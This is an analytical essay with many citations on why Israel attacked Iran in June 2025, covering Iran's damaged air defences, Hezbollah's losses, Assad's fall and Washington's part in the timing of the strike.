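That month Iranian state television showed an S-300 and a Bavar-373, Iran's home-built equivalent, firing at an imaginary target. The broadcaster said enemies had falsely claimed that Iran's long-range defences were out of action, according to the Times of Israel's *Iran displays Russian-made long-range air defense systems in military exercises* (2025). Nicole Grajewski noticed that the S-300 was working with an Iranian radar. So at least one launcher and some missiles had survived, but Iran may have been short of the Russian engagement radars to go with them. It is unclear whether the improvised combination could have hit a real aircraft.

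Iran also moved launchers, reportedly including S-300s, closer to Natanz and Fordow. The Financial Times found in late spring that many parts of the air defence system were intact or seemed to have been repaired. Russia was unlikely to send new S-300s soon because it needed them for its war in Ukraine. That left Iran relying on its own systems, such as the Bavar-373, the Khordad-15 and the Sevom Khordad. Iranian weapons of this kind had shot down American drones over the Persian Gulf, but had never faced a large air force.

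A propaganda video then revealed a weakness that had little to do with Israeli bombs. For 1.8 seconds it showed three screens displaying four radars inside a command centre near Natanz. Breaking Defense's *Iran's air defenses around Natanz nuclear site more 'brittle' than expected* (2025) reports that Lair and his colleagues identified the radars from the maps on the screens. The early-warning radars and the missile batteries appeared on separate displays, an arrangement Lair called "siloed and fragmented". This suggests that operators had to pass information between the systems by hand, which would slow them down when stealth aircraft left them little time to respond.

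Two seconds of film from one site is not enough to show how the whole country's defences worked. If the clip dates from Iran's April 2024 attack, which the rest of the video showed, the defences were fragmented before Israel struck any of them. Lair also thought the discovery changed surprisingly little for Natanz, since an attacker who got past the missiles would still have to reach halls deep underground.

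### June 2025 as a test

When Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, it had to begin with Iran's air defences again. *Iran Update* (Rezaei, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) lists an early-warning radar in Hamadan province, in western Iran, among the first targets. Israel may also have hit the air defence base that protected Fordow, about 16 km from the plant. Iranian media reported that a colonel and a soldier died at the base. Iranian defences went into action over Isfahan, Qom and several other places. Radakin's claim that the October 2024 strike "took down nearly the entirety of Iran's air defence system" was therefore an exaggeration, unless Iran had rebuilt a great deal in eight months.

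This time Mossad teams inside Iran used smuggled weapons to launch missiles and explosive drones at air defences just before or as the aircraft arrived, according to RUSI's *Operation Rising Lion*. Radars set up to detect aircraft crossing the border are of little use against a drone that takes off nearby. F-35s presumably hit other batteries in the first wave. RUSI noticed that strike aircraft were carrying JDAMs on the first night. These are guided bombs that a pilot has to release fairly close to the target, so Israel must have been confident early on that its crews could fly over Iran.

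Within days Israel claimed "full aerial superiority". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) found that Iranian videos showed anti-aircraft guns firing, but surface-to-air missiles were "notably absent". Iran's only confirmed successes were against one Israeli drone and one American cruise missile, and the missile had probably crashed on its own. The study mentions no loss of a crewed aircraft. According to the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2025), Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, said after the ceasefire that Israel could send fighters, and even the slower medium-altitude drones, into Iranian airspace every day.

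On the first anniversary of the 2024 strike, the Israeli military said it had "provided an operational advantage" for the June campaign, according to Iran International's *Israel says 2024 attacks on Iran paved way for June conflict* (2025). The military claimed to have dismantled "several" advanced missile systems, a more modest claim than unnamed officials had made a year earlier. It has an interest in presenting its operations as steps in a plan, but outside analysts broadly agree that the strike helped. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks the loss of the S-300s probably played a major role in Iran's failure.

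Nobody can say how large that role was, because Israel had so many other advantages in June. It had surprise and agents on the ground, had flown F-35s since 2016, and had rehearsed long-range attacks for years. Iran's radars and batteries also worked badly together. Most of these advantages would still have been there a year or two later, but Russia might eventually have replaced the S-300s, or Iran might have learned to run its surviving launchers with its own radars. Fear of losing aircraft therefore gave Israel some reason to attack soon, but a weaker one than the claim that Iran was "naked" implied.

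## How did Hezbollah's losses and Assad's fall change the risk of retaliation?

In October 2023 Netanyahu refused to attack Hezbollah, partly because he expected its rockets to destroy much of Tel Aviv. By November 2024 Israel had killed most of the group's senior commanders, and Hezbollah was firing about 100 rockets on a busy day, far fewer than the thousands Israelis had expected. Hezbollah then stayed out of the June 2025 war. Assad's fall in December 2024 made it harder for Iran to rearm Hezbollah and easier for Israeli aircraft to cross Syria, but Israel could probably have attacked Iran in June even if Assad had stayed in power.

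### What Hezbollah could threaten in 2023

Nobody outside Hezbollah knew how many rockets it had. *Precision Missiles, UAVs, and Tens of Thousands of Fighters*, published by the Tel Aviv research institute INSS twelve days after the Hamas attack, put the arsenal at 150,000 to 200,000 rockets, mortar bombs and missiles. *Hezbollah's Precision Threat to Israel* (Allison 2023) reported estimates of 130,000 to 150,000 and a more conservative one of about 70,000. The Alma Center, an Israeli group that studies the country's northern border, estimated 75,000, according to The Iran Primer's *Hezbollah-Israel Attacks & Arsenals*.

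Most of these weapons could not reach Tel Aviv, which is more than 100 km from Lebanon. INSS cites one breakdown of about 40,000 rockets with a range of 15–20 km, 80,000 with a range of up to 100 km, and 30,000 rockets and missiles with a range of 200–300 km. The medium-range rockets could reach Haifa and the rest of the north, while the long-range weapons were the main danger to Tel Aviv.

Only a small part of the arsenal was accurate. INSS thought Hezbollah had several hundred satellite-guided missiles, each carrying about 500 kg of explosives, while Allison cited Israeli estimates of only about 100. Even 100 was worrying, because five desalination plants produced most of Israel's drinking water and two power stations generated about a third of its electricity. Allison expected Hezbollah to fire masses of cheap rockets to keep Israel's interceptors busy while it aimed the guided missiles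 at targets like these. He doubted that Hezbollah could keep up such precise attacks for long.

Israeli planners worried most about the rate of fire. Pre-war estimates ranged from 1,500 to 8,000 launches a day. The Institute for the Study of War cites the lowest figure, while The Jerusalem Post reported that some Israeli officers thought 6,000 to 8,000 possible for a few days. Bloomberg reported that researchers at Israel's Reichman University expected 2,500 to 3,000 a day for three weeks and thought Israel's main defences against rockets would run out of interceptors. That would take 52,500 to 63,000 rockets. Even Alma's low estimate of the arsenal was enough for that, so the disagreement about the total mattered less than it seemed.

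Iran's two attacks on Israel in 2024 used about 300 ballistic missiles. Hezbollah was expected to launch up to ten times as many weapons in a single day, though most had much smaller warheads. Sources told The Jerusalem Post that Netanyahu feared an all-out war with Hezbollah would kill 5,000 to 10,000 Israelis.

### The attack that Israel called off

Hezbollah began firing across the border on 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas attacked. Israeli military intelligence warned that an invasion from Lebanon might follow. According to The Jerusalem Post, Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, and Yoav Gallant, the defence minister, recommended a pre-emptive strike on 11 October, with Halevi arguing that a country with two enemies should attack the stronger one before it can launch a surprise attack. The heads of the Mossad and of Shin Bet, the domestic security service, agreed.

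Gallant wanted more than 1,000 air strikes in the first 24 hours. He hoped to destroy 70–80% of Hezbollah's most important capabilities within minutes, according to Sama News' Arabic summary of a Wall Street Journal article, *بين غالانت ونتنياهو.. خلاف استراتيجي كاد يشعل جبهة لبنان*. The plan also included thousands of radios that the Mossad had fitted with explosives and sold to Hezbollah. In Ynet's *New details reveal how Israel protected Hezbollah pager operation after suspicions emerged*, Gallant describes an operation to eliminate Hezbollah's fighting force with these devices.

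Biden told Netanyahu not to attack. American officials examined the Israeli intelligence, including a report that Hezbollah fighters were crossing the border by paraglider, and found nothing to support it. Netanyahu then told Gallant and Halevi he opposed the plan. According to The Jerusalem Post, he said, "You see all of these buildings in Tel Aviv. They will all be destroyed." He added that Israel needed full American backing to invade Gaza. Benny Gantz and Gadi Eisenkot, two former chiefs of staff who were about to join the government, also opposed the attack. Of the ministers with a vote, only Gallant supported it. Eisenkot confirmed the dispute three months later, in AP's *An Israeli preemptive strike against Hezbollah was averted*, and said attacking would have been a "strategic mistake" and would probably have started a regional war.

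The participants disagree about what stopped the attack. Netanyahu says that he let the planes take off and recalled them when the paragliders turned out to be geese. Biden writes in his memoir that Netanyahu turned the planes around on Biden's advice, according to The Times of Israel's *Biden defends his support of Israel in presidential memoir*. Netanyahu had denied this in December 2023, as JNS's *J’lem denies Biden told Netanyahu to abort pre-emptive Hezbollah strike* reported. The mistaken sighting may explain why the planes came back that day, but it does not explain why the cabinet rejected a plan that Gallant and Halevi also defended on other grounds, such as the advantage of surprise.

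Netanyahu cited Hezbollah's rockets and American opposition when he rejected an attack on Hezbollah, and both had long helped to protect Iran's nuclear sites. He could be almost certain that Hezbollah would retaliate if Israel attacked it, whereas retaliation for an attack on Iran would have been likely but not certain. Even so, the episode is strong evidence that the rockets deterred Israel, because he rejected the attack in private, against the advice of his defence minister and most of his security chiefs.

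He may have overestimated the danger. Several senior sources told The Jerusalem Post that Israel could have hit Hezbollah just as hard in 2023 as it did a year later, and according to one account, the exploding devices would have done five times as much damage. Hezbollah fighters were expected to carry the radios only in wartime or on exercises, and Gallant says, according to Ynet, that most of the radios were in warehouses when Israel set them off. But many of the people making this argument wanted to attack at the time, and nobody can test their claim. The Reichman researchers still maintain that if Hezbollah had fully joined the war at the start, it would probably have done the damage they predicted.

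### The campaign of autumn 2024

Hezbollah chose a limited war. The Iran Primer counts more than 8,800 rockets, missiles and drones fired in the first year, or about 24 a day. Hezbollah mostly used short-range rockets and held back its more accurate missiles, as The Iran Primer's *Hezbollah's Iranian Arms* notes, so Israel still could not tell how much harm Hezbollah might do. Nasrallah had promised to keep firing until there was a ceasefire in Gaza. In *I was in the room when Israel decided to kill Nasrallah* (Horvitz, 2026), a veteran of Israeli intelligence argues that this promise trapped him, since he wanted neither to stop nor to fight an all-out war.

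On 25 August 2024, Netanyahu changed his mind about the danger of retaliation by Hezbollah. The group was preparing to launch several hundred rockets, perhaps as many as 1,000, including some at an intelligence headquarters near Tel Aviv. Israeli aircraft destroyed most of these on the ground, along with thousands of other rockets. Yonah Jeremy Bob and Elliot Kaufman, who interviewed Netanyahu for their book *In the War Room*, write in an extract in The Jerusalem Post that he now saw a way to avoid thousands of Israeli deaths: Israel could first destroy enough rockets and launchers to leave Hezbollah with little to retaliate with.

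Israel began planning a large attack for October but had to bring it forward. According to Gallant, Israel had already killed a Hezbollah member who suspected that the group's pagers were booby-trapped, and had bombed equipment sent to test them. It then learned that Hezbollah was examining some of the pagers anyway. If Hezbollah found the explosives, Israel would no longer be able to use the devices.

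On 17 September, Hezbollah's pagers exploded across Lebanon. Bob and Kaufman write that the explosions killed or wounded about 3,500 Hezbollah members, while Gallant gives a figure of more than 2,000 wounded. Two to four children died. The next day, radios and other devices exploded and wounded about 500 more members. Netanyahu thought the pager attack was especially damaging because important people carried the devices. An Israeli air force officer told Ben Kimon (2026), in *Behind Nasrallah’s elimination*, that Hezbollah also lost confidence in its own communications and people.

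Israel then turned to commanders and launchers. On 20 September it killed Ibrahim Aqil, who ran Hezbollah's operations and commanded its elite Radwan force. On 23 September it bombed about 1,300 sites, according to Lebanon24's *كتاب جديد عن حزب الله.. مجلة أميركية تكشفُ تفاصيله*, an Arabic summary of an article about Bob and Kaufman's book. Netanyahu told Bob and Kaufman that six hours of bombing had destroyed most of Hezbollah's ballistic missiles. Early estimates of the damage to the whole arsenal were lower. Israeli sources told the journalist Nadav Eyal, a guest on Ark Media's *OPERATION NORTHERN ARROWS*, that Hezbollah had lost about half of its ability to fire rockets. Israel National News reported that the Israeli military thought it had hit about half of the short- and medium-range rockets.

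On 27 September Israeli aircraft dropped 83 tons of bombs on Nasrallah's underground headquarters in Beirut and killed him. Israeli intelligence had followed him for years and expected him to move after the pager attack, but he stayed in a place it knew. Horvitz says nobody in the intelligence discussion he attended objected to killing Nasrallah, and that the officers recommended it because Nasrallah would never agree to a separate ceasefire in Lebanon.

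Israeli troops entered southern Lebanon a few days later. The Institute for the Study of War's *Israel’s Victory in Lebanon* (2024) concludes that by the end of the campaign Israel had killed nearly all of Hezbollah's top commanders and done far more damage than in the 2006 war. Israel also destroyed tunnel systems along the border, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Israel enjoys upper hand as ceasefire signals Hezbollah’s limits*. The bombing devastated parts of southern Lebanon and drove 1.2 million people from their homes.

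Hezbollah never fired the thousands of rockets a day that pre-war estimates had predicted. It fired an average of 44 a day in November, the Institute for the Study of War found, which is about 3% of the lowest estimate. Khalil El Helou, a retired Lebanese general, told Bloomberg that the group could not manage more than 100 a day because Israel kept hitting its stores and cutting the roads from the Bekaa Valley in eastern Lebanon. Hezbollah was also rationing its rockets. It fired much larger barrages in the last days before the ceasefire, probably so that it could claim victory, as it had in 2006.

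The ceasefire of late November required Hezbollah to withdraw its fighters and equipment from southern Lebanon and barred it from acquiring weapons. Hezbollah accepted these terms without an end to the war in Gaza, a condition Nasrallah had insisted on for a year.

### What Hezbollah had left

The main estimates of Hezbollah's surviving arsenal come from Israeli and American officials. JNS reported Gallant's estimate, and The Jerusalem Post's *IDF reveals Hezbollah missile arsenal severely depleted since beginning of operations* gave the first Israeli military figures. The New Arab's *Lebanon's Hezbollah aims to rebuild longer term despite Israeli blows* gave the American assessment, and ANI, an Indian news agency, reported a later Israeli one.

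| Who made the estimate | Date | What Hezbollah had left |
|---|---|---|
| Gallant | 29 October 2024 | About 20% of its rockets and missiles |
| Israeli military | November 2024 | Fewer than 1,000 of 5,000 medium-range rockets and about 10,000 of 44,000 short-range ones |
| US intelligence | Around the start of December 2024 | Less than half of its weapons stocks |
| Israeli military | July 2025 | 20–30% of its rockets and a couple of thousand launchers |

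These estimates do not all start from the same total. The Israeli military's November figures imply an original stock of 49,000 rockets, about a third of the commonly quoted 150,000. The smaller number may leave out mortar bombs and the tens of thousands of weapons with a range of 10 km or less. If 20% of 150,000 weapons survived, Hezbollah still had 30,000. On the November figures it had about 11,000, which would have lasted roughly four days at the rate of fire the Reichman researchers feared. The American estimate is the vaguest and most cautious. JNS pointed out that Hezbollah itself may not have known how much it had left.

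The two sides' estimates of Hezbollah's deaths were closer. One source familiar with Hezbollah's operations said it might have lost up to 4,000 people, according to Arab News' *Hezbollah faces long recovery, officials believe thousands of fighters killed*. An Israeli assessment in JNS put the dead at 4,000 to 5,000, with another 9,000 out of action. The Israeli military believes Hezbollah had 30,000 fighters before the war, according to JNS's *How Hezbollah’s Oct. 7 was foiled at the last moment*. By these Israeli figures, more than 40% of them were dead or out of action, though INSS had estimated a much larger force that included reservists.

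The threat to Israeli cities had shrunk by more than Hezbollah's rocket stockpile had. Hezbollah had to fire thousands of rockets within a few hours to overwhelm Israel's defences, which required launchers, trained crews and commanders who could contact those crews. Before the war it had tens of thousands of launchers. Gallant said that what remained was too disorganised to fire large volleys.

Hezbollah soon started to recover. L'Orient Today's *Hezbollah aims to rebuild longer term despite Israeli blows, US intel says* reported that American intelligence had found the group recruiting fighters even during the Israeli campaign and looking for ways to rearm, by making weapons in Lebanon and smuggling in others. Israel tried to stop it by continuing to bomb Lebanon after the ceasefire. L'Orient Today reported that by the summer of 2025 these attacks had killed at least 230 people, according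 to Hezbollah's television channel, and that the Lebanese army had dismantled more than 500 of the group's positions and depots in the south.

Neither effort stopped Hezbollah's recovery. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Israeli military said in 2026 that Hezbollah had received $1.5 billion since the ceasefire, all of it from Iran. Phenomenal World's *Hezbollah's Gamble* (2026) describes a year of rearming before the 2026 war. Hezbollah was therefore probably weakest in the first months after the ceasefire, which came less than seven months before Israel attacked Iran.

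### Why Hezbollah stayed out of the June 2025 war

Hezbollah only issued statements in support of Iran while Israel bombed Tehran in June 2025, The Christian Science Monitor reported. It could still fight. It had thousands of rockets by every estimate, and it opened fire in support of Iran when the 2026 war began, though by then it had had more time to rearm. Analysts disagree about how far its weakness explains its choice to hold back in 2025.

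ICT, the counter-terrorism institute at Reichman University, sees Hezbollah's weakness as the main constraint on retaliation. Hezbollah had lost its leader, its senior commanders and much of its system for controlling its forces, and it had also lost ground to rival parties in Lebanon. The institute concludes that Hezbollah recognised it was in no position to escalate.

Tal Beeri, who heads research at the Alma Center, argues that this view exaggerates the damage. He told The Jerusalem Post that Hezbollah stayed out of the war because it had received no religious directive to join. Hezbollah regards Iran's supreme leader as its highest religious authority, so on this account Tehran made the decision. The Alma Center's *Why Didn’t Hezbollah Join Iran in the War Against Israel* also stresses that Hezbollah held back even though Israel kept attacking its fighters and sites.

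An American official also attributed the decision to Tehran, telling The National (2025) that Iran had asked Hezbollah not to join to preserve "what is left of their strength". He is a single unnamed source from a government that had just bombed Iran, but his account explains why the directive Beeri describes never came. It also undercuts Beeri's larger point, because if Iran wanted to preserve what little strength Hezbollah had left, the group's weakness was a main reason for keeping it out.

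Hezbollah also had its own reasons to stay out. *Hezbollah's Israeli-Iranian Quandary* (Hage Ali, 2025) described a party that had to choose between its tie to Iran and the needs of Lebanon's Shiites, who had suffered most from the 2024 war. On 14 June the Lebanese press reported that Hezbollah had informally agreed with the government to stay out, after intensive diplomacy supported by France and the United States. Oxford Analytica thought that if Hezbollah joined anyway, the Lebanese army would have to intervene, which could lead to civil war.

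The best explanation for Hezbollah staying out of the war may be that its arsenal had already failed as a deterrent once Israel attacked on 13 June. TRENDS's *Why Has Hezbollah Remained Silent in Israel’s War against Iran* points out that Iran's leaders then had to decide afresh whether to use it. In 2023 they could have hoped that thousands of rockets a day would force Israel to stop. In June 2025 Hezbollah could have added some damage to that done by Iran's own missiles, but Israel would probably have responded with another campaign like the one in autumn 2024.

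Hezbollah's losses made attacking Iran less dangerous for Israel, even if Hezbollah joined the war. Before September 2024, an Israeli government that attacked Iran had to allow for Hezbollah launching thousands of rockets a day. By June 2025, the worst case was probably a few hundred. A full war in Lebanon would also have required aircraft that Israel needed over Iran, and Hezbollah's guided missiles might have hit Israeli air bases.

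Some risk of retaliation remained. Miri Eisin, a former Israeli intelligence officer, warned in November 2024 that Iran could still combine what Hezbollah had left with its allies in Syria, Yemen and Iraq. She told Bloomberg that Israel would not be able to stop them if they all fired at once. Hezbollah's losses also did little to improve Israel's supply of Arrow interceptors, so Iran's ballistic missiles were as hard to stop as before.

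Hezbollah's collapse may have increased the benefit of attacking Iran as well as reducing the risk of retaliation. *Hezbollah's Fall*, a late 2024 article from CSIS, a Washington research institute, argued that Hezbollah's strength had probably made Iran less interested in a nuclear warhead because it gave Iran another way to deter attacks. Without Hezbollah, Iran had more reason to move closer to a bomb, and Israel had more reason to strike before it did. The article nevertheless expected sabotage rather than open strikes on the main enrichment sites, because Israel still lacked bombs that could reach Fordow.

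### What Assad's fall added

Syrian rebels led by Ahmed al-Sharaa took Damascus on 8 December 2024, after an eleven-day offensive. Hezbollah had helped to keep Assad in power during Syria's civil war, but after its losses it could no longer do much to help him. Russia, his other protector, was busy with its war in Ukraine. The Jerusalem Post calls Assad's fall an unforeseen benefit for Israel, and Bob and Kaufman write that Netanyahu had not been aiming for it.

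Iran had supplied Hezbollah largely through Syria. Assad's fall cut those supply lines, according to Reuters' *Facing calls to disarm, Hezbollah ready to discuss weapons if Israel withdraws*. Israel had already disrupted the route by bombing the crossings between Syria and Lebanon and blocking an Iranian aircraft suspected of carrying weapons. Iran could repair roads and try again as long as Assad ruled, but the new Syrian government had no wish to help it.

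Assad's fall cut Hezbollah's supply route through Syria, but this can have made only a modest difference to the group's strength by June 2025. It did more to hinder rebuilding over the longer term. Hezbollah built most of its arsenal between the 2006 war and 2023. If it acquired 150,000 rockets in those 17 years, it added fewer than 9,000 a year on average, or about 4,400 every six months. Even if Iran had doubled that pace after Hezbollah's defeat, the group would by June 2025 have replaced only a small part of what it had lost, and it would still have lacked experienced commanders.

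In the days after Assad fled, Israel carried out about 480 strikes on Syrian military sites, including air defences. According to Lebanon24's summary of Bob and Kaufman's account, Israel destroyed 70% of Syria's main military capabilities. Israel wanted to keep these weapons from the new rulers and anyone else who might seize them. The strikes also removed a danger to Israeli aircraft flying to Iran. One of the shortest routes crosses Syria and Iraq, and in June 2025 Israel could use it without a hostile government in Damascus tracking its planes.

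But Assad's air defences had not stopped Israel from striking Iran in April and October 2024, probably by way of Syria both times. Israel reportedly destroyed some of these defences at the start of the October strike. It could have done the same in June 2025, so the attack that month did not depend on Assad's fall.

An open route through Syria was more useful in June than it would have been in October. The October strike was a single night's raid from a distance, but in June Israel dropped about 4,600 bombs over twelve days, according to Bob and Kaufman. Many aircraft had to fly further than in October and return to Iran repeatedly, which made refuelling more important. Open Syrian airspace therefore helped the tankers most, because they are hard to hide. Israel also no longer had to bomb Syrian radars just before the first wave, a step that might have warned Iran that aircraft were coming.

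Assad's fall saved Israel some effort and perhaps some losses, because it no longer had to fight its way across Syria as it had in October. Hezbollah's defeat saved it far more. If the group's arsenal had still been intact, Israel would have had to expect the war that Netanyahu had refused to start in 2023.

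## Why did Israel strike in June 2025, and what part did Washington play?

In autumn 2024, when Israel had just crippled Hezbollah and damaged Iran's air defences, Netanyahu ordered preparations for an attack on Iran. By March 2025 his government had reportedly decided to strike by June, with or without American help. Trump refused to support an attack in April and gave Iran 60 days to agree to a nuclear deal. Israel attacked on 13 June, the day after that deadline. By then Trump had stopped trying to prevent the attack, though American officials knew of no new evidence that Iran was rushing to build a bomb.

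### The orders of autumn 2024

Israel began some preparations well before Iran was weak. In the early 2020s its military intelligence moved people and money into studying Iran, and about six months before the Hamas attack of October 2023 the air force formed a small team to plan how to win control of Iranian airspace. But an official quoted in JNS's *The untold story of the Iran war* said planning for the attack "in its current form" began only in October 2024, when the military realised it had to prepare a whole campaign rather than a single precise raid. Until recently, even senior defence officials had thought an attack on Iran far-fetched.

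Accounts of when the preparations started differ by several weeks. The Washington Post's Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet report in *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year* that Netanyahu gave a general order to prepare after the October strike on Iran's air defences. Netanyahu himself dated the order to November, according to Ynetnews' *Netanyahu*. A New York Times reconstruction, reprinted by the NZ Herald, dates the start of preparations to December, after Assad's fall. In *Killing the 'brain trust'* (Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues, 2026), an Israeli air force general says the plans "became very concrete" after Hezbollah's defeat and Assad's fall.

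These dates are compatible if planning began in October, the order followed within weeks and the air force worked out the details once Syrian airspace was open. The timing matters because Trump won the American presidential election in early November. If planning did begin in October, Israel was preparing an attack before it knew who would be president. In *Israel's attack on Iran*, Porat calls Trump's victory pivotal and says that Netanyahu approved the plan soon afterwards. JNS says only that the result further emboldened those who already wanted to attack.

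Some of the evidence that Israel planned the war early dates from before it began. CSIS's *What Factors Drive U.S.-Israeli Differences on Iran's Nuclear Challenge?*, written in spring 2025, mentioned a reported instruction to the military to be ready to strike by mid-2025. According to Shih and colleagues, American intelligence agencies noticed the preparations late in 2024 and warned that Israel would probably attack in the first half of 2025. Accounts given after the war call for more caution, because people describing a successful war have a reason to say they planned it early. Netanyahu had more reason than most, since his rivals had accused him of passing up chances to hit Iran.

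JNS reports that by December Israel's leaders had stopped debating whether to attack and were discussing only when. In January an official met Ron Dermer, the minister of strategic affairs, and Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, and came away with the same impression. This was still short of a final decision, and Barak's plans of 2010 to 2012 had also looked serious but were not carried out. The firmest claim comes from two people who told Shih and colleagues that senior Israeli officials were privately saying they had decided by March to strike by June at the latest, with or without the United States.

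### Trump's refusal in April

Netanyahu visited the White House on 4 February and showed Trump four versions of an attack. Israel could act alone, lead with a little American support, share the operation fully or let the United States lead. He warned that Iran would rebuild its air defences. The Israelis also argued that preparing to attack would strengthen the American position in negotiations, and this seems to have convinced Trump. He let General Kurilla plan with the Israelis, and by mid-February Kurilla had three main options, ranging from refuelling and intelligence for an Israeli attack to an American-led attack. Trump also wrote to Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, to propose a deal.

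Israel then asked the United States to back a week of bombing in May. Jewish News' *Trump ‘blocked Israeli strike on Iran ahead of Netanyahu visit’*, which summarises a New York Times report, says this backing was seen as crucial both to the attack's success and to defence against retaliation. Netanyahu also asked for the American bunker-buster that could reach Fordow.

Trump's advisers disagreed about the plan. Kurilla and Mike Waltz, the national security adviser, reportedly supported it, while Vice President JD Vance and Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, warned of a wider war, according to The Media Line's *Trump Halts Israeli Strike on Iran, Opts for Nuclear Talks*. Trump chose to negotiate and told Netanyahu so when they met on 7 April. In the following days his advisers told the Israelis bluntly that they could not attack on their own.

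Netanyahu's account leaves out Trump's role in the delay. On the first day of the war, he said he had planned the attack for late April but various circumstances had prevented it. Ynetnews summed these up as "operational reasons". Shih and colleagues write that Trump's decision to negotiate delayed him. This explanation is more convincing because it agrees with the reports of Trump's refusal and because Netanyahu would hardly want to tell Israelis that an American president had stopped him. Operational problems may have added to the delay, since Porat says the military finished its preparations only in May.

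American and Iranian negotiators began meeting in April, with Oman mediating. At the end of May the United States offered written terms. Iran would eventually have to stop enriching uranium, but it could join a regional group of states that would produce nuclear power together. Porat says that Israel had persuaded Washington to demand an end to enrichment. If so, Israel helped set a condition much harsher than those of the 2015 deal, which let Iran keep enriching within limits. Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, still told colleagues around the start of June that a deal was close. Khamenei rejected the terms on 4 June.

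### Was the quarrel with Washington staged?

In late May, American intelligence agencies concluded that Netanyahu was about to attack Iran, alone if necessary, and that he planned much more than a raid on the nuclear sites. Trump warned him against it in a tense phone call. On 8 June, CIA director John Ratcliffe told Trump at Camp David that Israel would very probably strike soon. Ynetnews' *Days before the Iran strike* relays an NBC report that Trump then gave tacit approval and authorised limited American support.

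Netanyahu told Trump by phone on 9 June that the attack would go ahead. According to the NZ Herald, Trump made no commitments during the call but told his advisers afterwards, "I think we might have to help him." Israel attacked early on 13 June, which Iran International counted as the 61st day since Trump's ultimatum.

Israeli officials describe much closer cooperation. One told Berman, in *How an Israeli-American deception campaign lulled Iran*, that Trump had helped to deceive Iran from 9 June. That day Israeli television reported that Trump had told Netanyahu to drop the idea of an attack, which the official said was false. Israel also announced that Dermer and the head of the Mossad would fly to see Witkoff before the next American–Iranian talks, due on 15 June, although nobody had arranged such a meeting. Mediaite's *Israeli Officials Tell Axios 'We Had a Clear U.S. Green Light'* reported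 that several Israeli officials told Axios they had "a clear U.S. green light".

American officials at first distanced Washington from the attack. On 12 June, Axios' *U.S. told Israel it won't participate in an Israeli strike on Iran* (2025) reported that Washington had refused to join an Israeli strike. An American source added that Trump had not coordinated his public warnings with Israel. When the attack began, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called it "unilateral action".

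Each side benefited from its version. Israel gained from seeming to have American support, since Iran then had to fear that the United States would join the war. Rubio was trying to keep Iran from firing at American forces in the region. Trump's interest changed overnight, and when he woke to find Fox News celebrating the first strikes, he began hinting to reporters that he had played a larger part than people realised. In November 2025 he claimed to have been "very much in charge" of the attack, according to RBC-Ukraine's *'I was in charge for that'*. Axios' *It was a headfake* (2025) had already noted that his aides worked hard to present him as a leader in total command.

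Trump's opposition in April to an Israeli strike was almost certainly real. One person told Mekhennet and colleagues that every report of a rift was false, but other sources date the deception much later. JNS says it began in late May, and Berman's official says Trump knew of the operation from 9 June.

The last few days before the attack are harder to judge. The denial of 12 June is weak evidence, because someone taking part in a deception would have said the same. After the attack, an American official said that Trump had not meant his appeals for diplomacy to mislead Iran, but that it was welcome if they did. The official had a motive to deny bad faith, since Trump was hoping to bring Iran back to negotiations. Most likely, Trump opposed an attack until early June, stopped trying to prevent it when he saw that Netanyahu was determined, and then let the appearance of a quarrel continue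 because it was useful.

### The claim that Iran was close to a bomb

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, reported that Iran had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Porat writes that this was enough for nine warheads. Israeli intelligence told Trump in February that Iran could complete the enrichment within days, though it still lacked other parts of a weapon.

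The claim that Iran was working on those other parts was more contested. From 2023 the CIA gathered evidence that Iranian scientists were looking for faster ways to build a crude nuclear device if Khamenei approved one. The agency thought such a device would take about six months to build and that a missile could not carry it. Israeli officials believed the scientists had also gone back to studying a detonation system, plastic explosives and neutron radiation.

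Gabbard told the Senate on 25 March that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that Khamenei had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003 (Jewish Insider, *Gabbard*, 2025). She also said Iranian officials were talking more openly about acquiring a weapon. She called the uranium stockpile unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons (Gandhi, *Iran not pursuing nukes, but uranium stockpile at its highest, says Gabbard*). Trump later said he did not care what she had said and that Iran had been very close to a bomb.

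Israeli analysts did not flatly contradict her. Mekhennet and colleagues report that neither the CIA nor the Mossad believed Iran had begun building a bomb. Ariel Levite, a former Israeli arms control official, called the dispute "hairsplitting". Iran was shortening the time it would need to assemble a weapon, and the same evidence could mean that Khamenei had decided to build one or that he wanted to be able to.

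Porat goes further and says the "final straw" was Israeli proof that Iran had obtained trigger components and carried out successful weapons experiments. This claim is doubtful. American analysts who saw Israel's intelligence that spring found nothing startlingly new in it. Jacob Nagel, a longtime adviser to Netanyahu on the Iranian programme, strongly supported the attack but said there was never a "smoking gun" showing that the scientists had broken new ground on forbidden work. Netanyahu acknowledged in interviews during the war that Iran was still months or a year away from a weapon.

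Israeli officials also argued that Iran might begin assembling a weapon without Israel being able to detect it, a worry one of them raised with Shih and colleagues. The worry was serious, but it had applied ever since Iran began enriching to 60%, so it does not explain the choice of 2025. Netanyahu gave a more specific reason. He said he had expected the collapse of Iran's alliances to push it towards a bomb, and that this had happened. Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator, also found it unsurprising that Iran would edge back towards the nuclear option after so many setbacks. Israel's victories of 2024 may therefore have made an attack seem more urgent as well as easier.

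In June the IAEA complained that Iran was not cooperating. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's board on 9 June that until Iran answered the outstanding questions he could not "provide assurance that Iran’s nuclear programme is exclusively peaceful", UN News (2025) reported. On 12 June the board declared Iran in violation of its obligations, for the first time in 20 years. Grossi said in an interview that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. The vote gave Israel a useful justification, but it cannot have caused the attack, because Netanyahu had told Trump three days before it that he was going ahead.

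### Why Israel did not wait

Israel's military reasons explain the timing better. Netanyahu said that Iran was trying to reach a production rate of 300 ballistic missiles a month, or 10,000 in three years. At that rate, Iran would have built about as many missiles in a month as it fired at Israel in both 2024 attacks, and it could have doubled an arsenal of 3,000 in ten months. This forecast is hard to reconcile with Radakin's estimate that the October strike had stopped production for a year, but Porat says there were signs that Iran was trying to resume production quickly. Even if Netanyahu exaggerated the rate, Israel could expect to face more missiles the longer it waited.

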